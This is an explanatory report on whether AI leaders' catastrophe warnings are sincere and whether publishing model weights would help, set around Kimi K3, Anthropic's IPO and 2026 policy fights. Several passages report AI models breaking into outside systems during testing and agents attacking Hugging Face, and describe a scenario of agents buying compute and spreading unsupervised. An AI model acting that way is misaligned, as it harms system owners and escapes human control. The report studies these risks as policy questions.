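# Do AI company leaders mean their safety warnings, and would opening their models help?

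## What the companies say and what they could open

Leaders of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies have warned in public that their systems could cause a catastrophe. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, have both done so while their companies raised money to build more of them. Critics suspect that the warnings serve the companies by making their products sound powerful and by inviting rules that small rivals could not afford to follow. Some of these critics propose a test of sincerity: a leader who really feared so much power in one firm would give some of it away by publishing the company's models, opening its tools or donating computing power to science. This test combines the question of whether the leaders are sincere, which is about people and incentives, with the question of whether opening the models would do any good.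 The second depends on the technology and who would use it, whatever Altman or Amodei privately believe.

### How the companies earn money, and why they might warn

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The American companies OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) make most of the best-known ones. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceX and Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek also build large models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all depend on closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's or a partner's service.

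Customers pay for a closed model by subscription or by usage, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads and writes. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier, and that most of it came from usage fees. Anthropic's customers are mainly businesses. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and 27.4% Gemini, but only 5.4% Claude.

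The largest bill is for compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, counted at least $269 billion of compute that Anthropic has committed to buy from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also resell Anthropic's models, and Google competes with Anthropic as well.

A firm in this position warns that its product might be catastrophic partly because US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors what could go wrong. A company that leaves out a risk may be sued. In October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). A careful lawyer would want that warning in the filing whatever the directors thought of the risk.

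Some people inside the companies do believe the warnings. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, studying how to make AI systems do what people intend. In September he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He was writing in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted both men. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) responded to the objection that someone who believes this should stop building. He argued that the size of the risk is not fixed, and that the people who build AI can raise or lower it by how they build.

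A worried company also has a reason to warn publicly instead of quietly slowing down, because a firm that slows down alone loses customers to faster competitors. OpenAI's leaders made this case in November. They said they had paused training and testing of their most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), and they asked for rules that would bind every laboratory.

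But rules that apply to every company can be harder for startups to meet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, and a startup does not. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules meant to restrain big firms come to serve them instead. A simpler suspicion is that the companies want credit for caution without slowing down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Anthropic's talk of a pause in June, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down", in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

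These motives can coexist, and a chief executive with any one of them could write much the same essay. An outsider can therefore infer little from a warning's wording about why its author wrote it.

### Weights, and how far a company can open a model

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers. In training, a computer gives the model a piece of text, has it predict the next token, compares the prediction with the real token, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers are called weights, or parameters, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Anyone with the weights, a modest amount of code and enough compute can run the model, or alter it by training it a little further on text they choose.

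The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer or a partner controls. OpenAI's Astra models, the first of which came out in September 2026, are a current example. Users send every request to those machines and get back an answer, so the company can filter requests, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts, or fix a fault for all users on the same day. These measures, along with training the model to refuse some requests, are the company's safeguards.

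An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The most important example in 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were released on 27 July on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Hospitals and universities could then run K3 on their own machines without sending data to Moonshot or paying it for each token. Criminals could also run it, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. Moonshot cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

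Both camps accept this last fact but disagree about what follows from it. Amodei, in a post for Anthropic, gave it as a reason open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the main letter companies have signed in defence of open weights, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

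The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes open-weight models as ones whose weights are public without the full training code or data; open-source AI adds the code, information about the data, and a right to use and modify the whole. For example, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its training data and code. A researcher can probe what a model does with the weights alone, but having the data and code as well makes it possible to trace a behavior back to the text that produced it, or repeat the training with one thing changed.

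People use "open-source" and "open-weight" loosely. Moonshot calls K3 open-source, and Lv (2026) repeats the label in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. According to Lv, Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure under a modified MIT licence (the MIT licence is a short and very permissive software licence). Lv's list does not include training data. The licence for K3's predecessor already required the largest commercial users to display the model's name, as Willison noted. K3 is an open-weight model as this report uses the term.

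K3's weights are free to download, but they fill 1.56 terabytes, far more than a home computer can work with, and running them takes a rack of specialised chips. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its compute, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights lets other firms with spare machines serve the customers that Moonshot could not. For the same reason, a company that earns its money from metered use would hesitate to publish, since any cloud provider could then host its model and keep the fee.

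A closed model's abilities can also be partly copied without anyone stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. Amodei argued in his post for Anthropic that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and he asked for a crackdown. The signatories of the Microsoft letter defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique and wanted the law to target only unlawful extraction. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that advocates of openness fear a broad rule against distillation would in practice restrict open-weight models, even ones that their makers developed independently.

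### Three different worries

"Dangerous" covers at least three things in these arguments, and people who talk past each other are often worried about different ones.

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to do harm, and the model works as that person wants. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the standard examples. Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg about the news of AI-made viruses and warned of bioweapons that could kill tens of millions of people.

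Loss of control means that an AI system does serious harm that nobody asked for, and people cannot stop it in time. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken into outside computer systems during testing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a more extreme version, in which AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks without anyone directing them.

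Concentration of power means that a few companies, people or states control AI or what it makes possible. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, fear a small group of corporate and government gatekeepers. Amodei's first concern, in the post for Anthropic, is an authoritarian government with stronger models than America's. He considers it irrelevant to that danger whether the models' weights are public, and he wants to keep powerful chips out of China because of it. A critic who worries about gatekeepers could object that this leaves frontier AI in fewer hands, so people who all fear concentration can still disagree about policy.

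Publishing weights is the clearest example of a measure that can ease one worry and worsen another. It spreads power by letting more firms and countries build on a strong model, but it also lets more people with bad intentions run the model where nobody is watching. The effect on the risk of losing control of AI is less clear. Outside researchers can study a model much more freely when they have the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But if a published model turns out to behave badly on its own, its maker cannot recall the copies.

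Mandatory testing before release should catch some models that would help a terrorist or deceive their operators, but the expense weighs more on a small developer than on a large one. Mishcon de Reya raised a similar concern that restricting access to models with strong hacking skills may favour big companies without stopping sophisticated attackers from getting such skills elsewhere. How much such rules burden smaller developers depends on where the threshold is set. For example, a rule that exempts every model below the frontier would hardly affect a university laboratory.

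Competition is a third example. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blamed a commercial "race to the bottom" for making the risks of AI more acute. Both can be right, because rivalry keeps any single firm from controlling the field but also shortens the time each firm spends checking its models. The leading companies could restore some of that time by agreeing on pacing, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. However, a few large rivals would then be deciding together how fast the field moves.

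### Trust in the leaders and support for open weights

The two questions are separate, though many people who trust the companies' leaders are wary of open weights, and many who distrust them want the weights published. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, says that scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, and he mocked Amodei's wish for a regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, as Fortune (2026) reported. Ball takes the opposite view. He wrote in September that "a genuine loss of control event" is entirely possible, and Scientific American quoted his description of a world dominated by open-weight models as "a dystopian hellscape".

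Others hold the remaining combinations of views. Altman, Ball's chief executive, responded favourably to Amodei's September call to slow down, and OpenAI signed the letter supporting open weights. He is an imperfect example, because OpenAI sells closed models and has warned Washington about powerful open-weight ones. Campaigners for a halt to frontier development both distrust the companies and oppose publishing model weights. In 2023 Holly Elmore, who later founded PauseAI US, led a protest against the release of model weights outside Meta's San Francisco office. In 2025 PauseAI members demonstrated at Google DeepMind's London office over what they considered a broken safety promise.

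| | Favours open weights | Wary of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the leaders' warnings as sincere | Sam Altman: backs pacing, and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter | Dean Ball: fears loss of control and a world dominated by open-weight models |
| Distrusts the leaders | David Sacks: sees a risk of regulatory capture in the scrutiny of open models | PauseAI campaigners: have protested against published weights and against a closed developer |

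The table's trust category combines whether people believe company leaders are sincere with whether they want those leaders in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objected to letting the industry police itself. Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic, took the danger as seriously as any chief executive does and trusted the companies less because of it.

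### July to December 2026

The launch of Kimi K3 merged the dispute over open weights with the one over companies' motives. Reports spread that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and much of the industry came together to defend open weights. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to join, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

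- 14 July: Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight to test frontier models before release, the first of the month's manifestos in the list that Axios compiled.
- 16 July: Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) described as further narrowing the gap between Chinese and American models, and it published the weights eleven days later.
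- 24 July: Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, in a letter that had 235 corporate signatories by early August, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.
- 27 July: Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported, and asked for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.
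- 28 July: Zuckerberg published an essay that presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future in the hands of a few companies and governments.
- 28 July: More than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported.
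- 12–13 September: Amodei called for the industry to slow down, citing among other things an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and both Altman and Musk responded favourably.
- 19 November: Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest such offering on record, and ended the day with a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).
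- 30 November: Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each one.

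## The case that safety warnings serve the companies

In September 2026, after Amodei and Altman both called for slower development, Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what their companies stood to gain from alarming people. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators cited in Burke's report, which ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety checks. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's Liz Bourgeois pointed to OpenAI's September pause in training.

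The suspicion goes back at least to March 2023, when Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter asking for a pause on giant AI experiments. By October, Schneier on Security (2023), security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, was advising readers to look for the motives behind such declarations in the words they use, since one camp talks about safety and another about ethics or integrity. The quarrel became personal in 2025, when Huang said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei vehemently denied this in an interview that Fortune (2025) called "emotionally charged".

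Sceptics who call the warnings hype make several different accusations, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes three and rejects them all: that talk of danger makes the product sound powerful, that it distracts from nearer harms, and that it invites rules that would keep out competitors. Burke's report also points to the elections and share sales of late 2026.

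### Danger as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the charge that the warnings are advertising. AI companies spend enormous sums on a business whose profits lie mostly in the future, so they have to persuade investors and customers that the technology will be extraordinarily powerful. Hardly anything sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation, and Serazio writes that such a machine can "surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and they could do so even if they are true.

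In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argued that stories about rogue AI agents win press coverage and impress potential investors, and that the environmental damage the companies do is the greater threat. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, used the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. Jones was particularly annoyed with journalists who repeat an executive's 10% or 20% chance of extinction without asking where the number came from.

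In April 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the general public. It instead gave the model to a coalition including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, whose members would use it to find and patch weaknesses in important software, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. A sceptic can point out that this was superb publicity, and that the $100 million in usage credits Anthropic gave the participants looks a lot like a free trial for large customers. But a company that keeps a product from the public gives up sales, and the model also worried security experts outside Anthropic. If their worry was justified, the warning was true. That would weaken Jones's claim that the warnings come without evidence, but it would not affect Serazio's argument, which does not depend on the warnings being false.

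Serazio's version would be hard to defend if frightening talk put buyers off. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, wrote that airlines found that voicing a fear about flying hurt them more than keeping quiet. The comparison is at best suggestive, because airline passengers risk their own lives, whereas a bank buying a coding agent may want the most powerful one it can get and expect any catastrophe to fall on everyone else.

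Serazio's own research may be a bigger problem for the charge. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so when the companies pay for a message, they seem to sell convenience. A defender could reply that commercials are for consumers and the warnings are for investors. That is possible, and one could check whether business orders and investment rise or fall after a prominent warning.

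Huang wants the warnings to stop, even though Nvidia has perhaps more to gain than any other company from excitement about AI. If fear sold AI, he would have a good reason to welcome the warnings. Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang told CBS there was a 0% chance of the world ending by 2030, and that the people saying otherwise "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Huang added that he did not know what the reasons were.

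### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that people were once again discussing existential risk while neglecting dangers that exist today. Her example was military AI, where "these systems are already used to kill people". Burke's report listed other subjects that the companies would find less comfortable to discuss than extinction, including the environmental cost of data centres, mass surveillance, and AI agents that had hacked into outside systems.

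Academic critics of AI hype have made this argument for years. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna run a podcast and newsletter called Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In one issue, they criticized a policy proposal that located the danger of advanced models in their weights, objecting that it overlooked the large-scale theft of creative work, the exploitation of workers who clean up what the models produce, and the pollution of the information people rely on. They also criticize people who aren't selling shares in an AI company. In May, Bender and Hanna (2026) spent an episode on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held about the existential threat of AI. Siddharth Garg of New York University blames both sales pitches and predictions of doom for drawing attention away from "short-term harms that can be foreseen", according to NYU's *AI snake oil is here, and it’s a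 distraction*.

Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* that Huang also calls the fear of extinction a "distraction". But while Shoker wants more scrutiny of what AI already does, Huang thinks safety is mainly an engineering problem and that existing law should hold companies to account before legislators write new laws.

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms could be right even if nobody is lying. It is right only if that talk takes up time and newspaper space that present harms would otherwise have received. But interest in the two might rise together. It plausibly did in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other people's computers, because the break-ins were both a present harm and a small example of losing control of AI.

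It would also count against the charge if a company leader brought up present harms unprompted, and Amodei does this to some extent. His June policy proposals included workplace protections against AI-related job losses and limits on the use of AI in warfare and domestic surveillance, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*. So he fits poorly with the picture of an executive who talks about the end of the world to avoid talking about surveillance. But those proposals do little to answer Bender and Hanna's complaints about creative work and labour, or Marx's about the environment. That leaves a narrower charge, that the leaders choose which present harms to discuss and leave out the ones that would hurt them most.

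### Elections and share listings

Burke suggested that the answer to her question might be the November midterm elections and the money the companies and their investors stood to make from selling shares. In her account, the companies saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to advertise their safety work and present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market when they needed to raise money.

In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, the journalist Judd Legum (2026) described the same moment as difficult for the industry. American firms had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, and Chinese rivals had then released models with many of the same capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Legum quoted the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who thought Anthropic and OpenAI were "in a panic mode" because their opportunity was shrinking right before they planned to go public.

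These claims are easier to test than most because elections and share sales have dates. On 11 September, Altman announced that OpenAI would drop its plan to go public in 2026, citing everything happening with AI safety. That is evidence against the claim that the warnings were meant to help OpenAI sell shares that autumn. It doesn't defend Amodei against the same claim, because Anthropic went ahead with its offering in November.

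The warnings are also much older than the share sales. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recounts. A share sale in 2026 cannot explain what Altman wrote in 2015, but it might explain why the warnings became so much louder in September. If the midterms or the share sales were the reason, the warnings should have faded once those were over. Altman and Brockman proposed limiting superintelligence almost four weeks after the midterms, which is some evidence against the electoral explanation. It is not evidence against the share-sale explanation, because OpenAI had still not sold shares by then.

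The electoral motive looks weaker. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", and Martindale (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over safety fears* that the Chinese authorities also dismissed the leaders' concerns as fearmongering. A company hoping to please the federal government in September 2026 would have picked another subject. The benefit would have to come indirectly, from voters or the next Congress, which is conceivable given how unpopular AI is with the American public.

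When a company publishes a safety warning close to a product update, the timing is weaker evidence of a marketing motive than it seems. Quartz called the timing of Amodei's long January essay on AI risks "marketing-grade" because Anthropic updated a feature of Claude the same day. But Anthropic updates its products so often that an essay published on almost any day would coincide with something new to sell.

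### Rules that shut out rivals

According to Alexander, the most popular accusation is that the companies want regulation because it would protect them. Its best-known proponent is Sacks, a venture capitalist and presidential adviser. On the All-In podcast in July, he said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" and argued that calling Chinese open models stolen property would scare American developers away from building on them, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). McNamee thinks the companies want the government to ban competing open models in the name of safety. Mike Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, wrote in July that Anthropic opposed a ban on open-weight models but wanted to ban everything that makes them good.

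Writers on the left and in the libertarian press have made versions of this charge. In the left-leaning New Republic, Kate Aronoff wrote that Amodei, like every chief executive, wants to write his own rules. Matthew Petti made a related argument in *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason. He wrote that the fear of superintelligence drives decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. His complaint is about effects, so it could be right even if every leader were sincere.

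Huang's complaint fits with Sacks's, although Huang told CBS that the companies were not really asking for more laws. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do ...", he said. In September Sacks told the companies to stop demanding an approval process that would take precedence over product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm its product causes. He also told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). If official approval did shield a company from lawsuits, only the firms that could afford the approval would be protected.

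Legum's criticism is harder to combine with this one. He called Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless". If they are too weak to restrain Anthropic, it is hard to see how they would keep out Moonshot. Rules could be weak on the pace of development and strict on who may release a model, but a critic who makes both charges has to say which proposals are weak and which are strict. The charge of self-interest would be less convincing if a company supported rules that burdened it more than its rivals, such as strict testing for frontier developers with an exemption for everyone else. The question of regulatory capture is whether the companies' actual proposals look like this.

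The sceptics have interests too. A slowdown would hurt Nvidia's sales. In August, Huang said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by mid-September he put the risk at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups were helping to spread the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", and that they had their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated. Johnston also conceded that well-funded groups promote the warnings. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but if a financial interest is enough to discredit Amodei's warning, it is also enough to discredit Huang's reassurance.

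### Cheap talk and costly signals

All of these charges are stronger because warnings are easy to give. Economists call statements cheap talk when they are easy to make and commit the speaker to nothing. Cheap talk may be true, but someone who didn't believe it could say it just as easily. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice, one that a sincere speaker would find worthwhile more often than an insincere speaker would.

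An example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that of 100 AI company leaders, 50 sincerely fear a catastrophe and 50 are strategic, meaning that they talk about catastrophe when it benefits them. An outsider who knows only this should give any one leader a 50% chance of being sincere. Suppose also that 90% of the sincere leaders would issue a public warning, and that 80% of the strategic ones would too, because it brings good publicity. Finally, suppose that 50% of the sincere leaders would do something expensive, such as halting a profitable product, but only 10% of the strategic ones would.

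| What the outsider sees | Sincere leaders | Strategic leaders | Chance that this leader is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader issues a warning | 45 | 40 | 45 of 85, or 53% |
| The leader performs the costly act | 25 | 5 | 25 of 30, or 83% |
| The leader does not perform the costly act | 25 | 45 | 25 of 70, or 36% |

The warning raises the outsider's confidence that the leader is sincere by three percentage points, and the costly act raises it by 33. Repeating the warning adds almost nothing, because a leader who has warned the public once will probably do so again, sincere or not. A more suspicious outsider, who started at 20%, would reach only 22% after the warning but 56% after the act.

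An act is informative to the extent that one kind of leader is more likely to perform it than the other. Even a ruinously expensive act would leave the outsider at 50% if both kinds were equally likely to perform it. In the last row of the table, the act's absence is a reason for doubt but far from proof, because half of the sincere leaders in this example never perform it.

Sacks has in effect asked the companies to show they mean their warnings by giving something up. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". That month he also told CBS that fears about AI were turning into a panic, and CBS News summed up his position in the headline *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. By late October he had a harsher theory, according to 历史的进城 (2026) in *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明*.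 He said Anthropic was moving as fast as anyone on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. In his view, Amodei called for a slowdown knowing that the whole world would never agree to one, because he wanted an alibi in case things went badly.

This argument has some merit. A company risks little by offering to slow down if everybody else does when refusal is nearly certain. Suppose, in another invented example, that slowing down would cost a company $10 billion and its leaders see a 1% chance that its rivals will accept. The expected cost of the offer is then only $100 million, which may be less than the goodwill is worth. But a sincere leader who expected a refusal might make the same offer to put pressure on the others, and might also keep going afterwards for fear of falling behind. The alibi theory and the sincere one predict much the same behaviour here,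 so the offer is weak evidence for either.

Unilateral acts are more informative. In September, Legum saw no substantive indication that Anthropic was reining in the development of its models, which puts the company in the last row of the example. OpenAI's pause in training and its abandoned share sale may belong in the row above, as may the sacrifices Amodei says Anthropic has made. How much weight each deserves depends on whether a purely strategic company would have done the same. Burke described the stock market that autumn as jittery, so a chief executive with no fear of AI might also have put off a listing, and might have cited safety because it was a more flattering explanation than weak demand.

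### Sincere beliefs that happen to pay

A critic can also accept that the leaders mean their warnings. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He still accused the companies of gambling with people's lives.

A company that fears very powerful AI can justify building it by arguing, roughly, that somebody is going to build it, that it would be better if the builders were careful, and that the company is more careful than the others. The argument continues that the company should stay near the front, which takes a great deal of money, because a company that falls behind has no influence over how things go. Anthropic has used part of this argument in public. The New Republic quotes the company as suggesting that a pause might be worthwhile, but that pausing now could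 let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically".

Each step of the argument could be true, but someone who cared only about getting rich would reach the same conclusion. The leaders of every laboratory can also make this argument about the others, and they cannot all be the most careful. The industry can fill up with people who find the argument persuasive without anyone being dishonest. People who think AI is dangerous and that this is a reason not to build it mostly do not found AI companies, or they leave, as Coxon did. Those who remain in charge are disproportionately people whose beliefs allow them to continue.

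Amodei acknowledged much of this in his January essay, where he wrote that the money and strategic value at stake make AI very hard to restrain. He called this "the trap". Quartz agreed with the description and added that Amodei is in the trap himself and collecting revenue.

On this view, proving that the leaders are sincere would settle much less than either side usually supposes. Private emails, or Amodei's statements from before he had a company, could refute the claim that he invented the danger, but they could not show that he would stop when necessary, because he has never had to choose between his belief and his financial interest. A decision to act on that belief against the company's financial interest would count against this criticism. For example, a leader might say in advance what test result would make the company halt, get that result, and then halt while a less careful rival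 carried on. Promises that the companies made before they knew what they would have to give up to keep them come closest to such a test.

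## The case that the leaders mean what they say

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave three reasons in October 2026 for thinking that the warnings are not a corporate plot: experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried as the people inside them, the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". He considers the accusations "clearly false". His first two reasons are good evidence, though they prove somewhat less than he claims, and the third is weaker.

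### Experts outside the companies

Alexander relies mainly on the 2024 round of a survey that Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has run four times. That round covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics. According to Alexander, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

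The 2023 round produced somewhat lower numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of 2,778 researchers gave a chance of 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question. On one wording, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. If over half of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10%, the median had risen to at least 10%. Researchers may have become more worried in a year, or Alexander may have picked the wording that draws the highest answers, since one version of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023.

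Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of how the questions framed the risk and of AI Impacts' ties. Grace defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only about 15% of the researchers she contacted in 2023 took part, but her invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause. However, guesses from people who have barely considered the subject may not be worth much.

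It is less clear whether outsiders are "just as" worried. Grace found medians of at least 5% in both industry and academia, but the two groups could still differ. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the frontier-laboratory staff that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample is small, and someone who doubts that growth will be explosive may still fear AI.

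More recent polls also suggest that researchers are concerned. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% wanted to push ahead. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that, by November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys used different questions, so the difference between their results can't be read as a trend.

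Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Both began to warn the public in 2023, and Hinton put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is not quite right for Hinton, who worked at Google until he quit that year. The only one of the three with an AI company to promote is LeCun, who runs a $3 billion one and says he isn't worried.

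The political scientist Dave Karpf raises a stronger objection than any complaint about sampling. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the insiders believe their warnings but saw no reason why anyone else should. He pointed out that practically the entire AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement that grew up around blogs about reasoning and AI risk. If a belief has spread through one social circle, fifty people who hold it are weaker evidence than fifty who each reached it independently. This objection greatly weakens the testimony of former safety researchers. It weakens the survey less, because only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social impact of such machines.

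So the companies did not make the danger up, which answers one version of the hype charge. But a cynical chief executive could still use a professor's sincere fear to pitch investors. To find out whether the leaders themselves are afraid, we have to look at what they said and did.

### What the leaders said before they had companies

Amodei has the best early record of concern about AI's risks. According to Alexander, he took part in a discussion in October 2013 about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The transcript is 62 pages long. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he joined the AI field in 2014 and was working on AI's risks "as early as 2016". The two accounts are compatible if he was discussing the risks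 before they became his job.

In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety. The safety team then consisted of him and the researcher Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which organisations would neglect safety, and he hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Alexander takes this story from the New Yorker. Hedley told the magazine that Brockman kept returning to the question "How do we win?"

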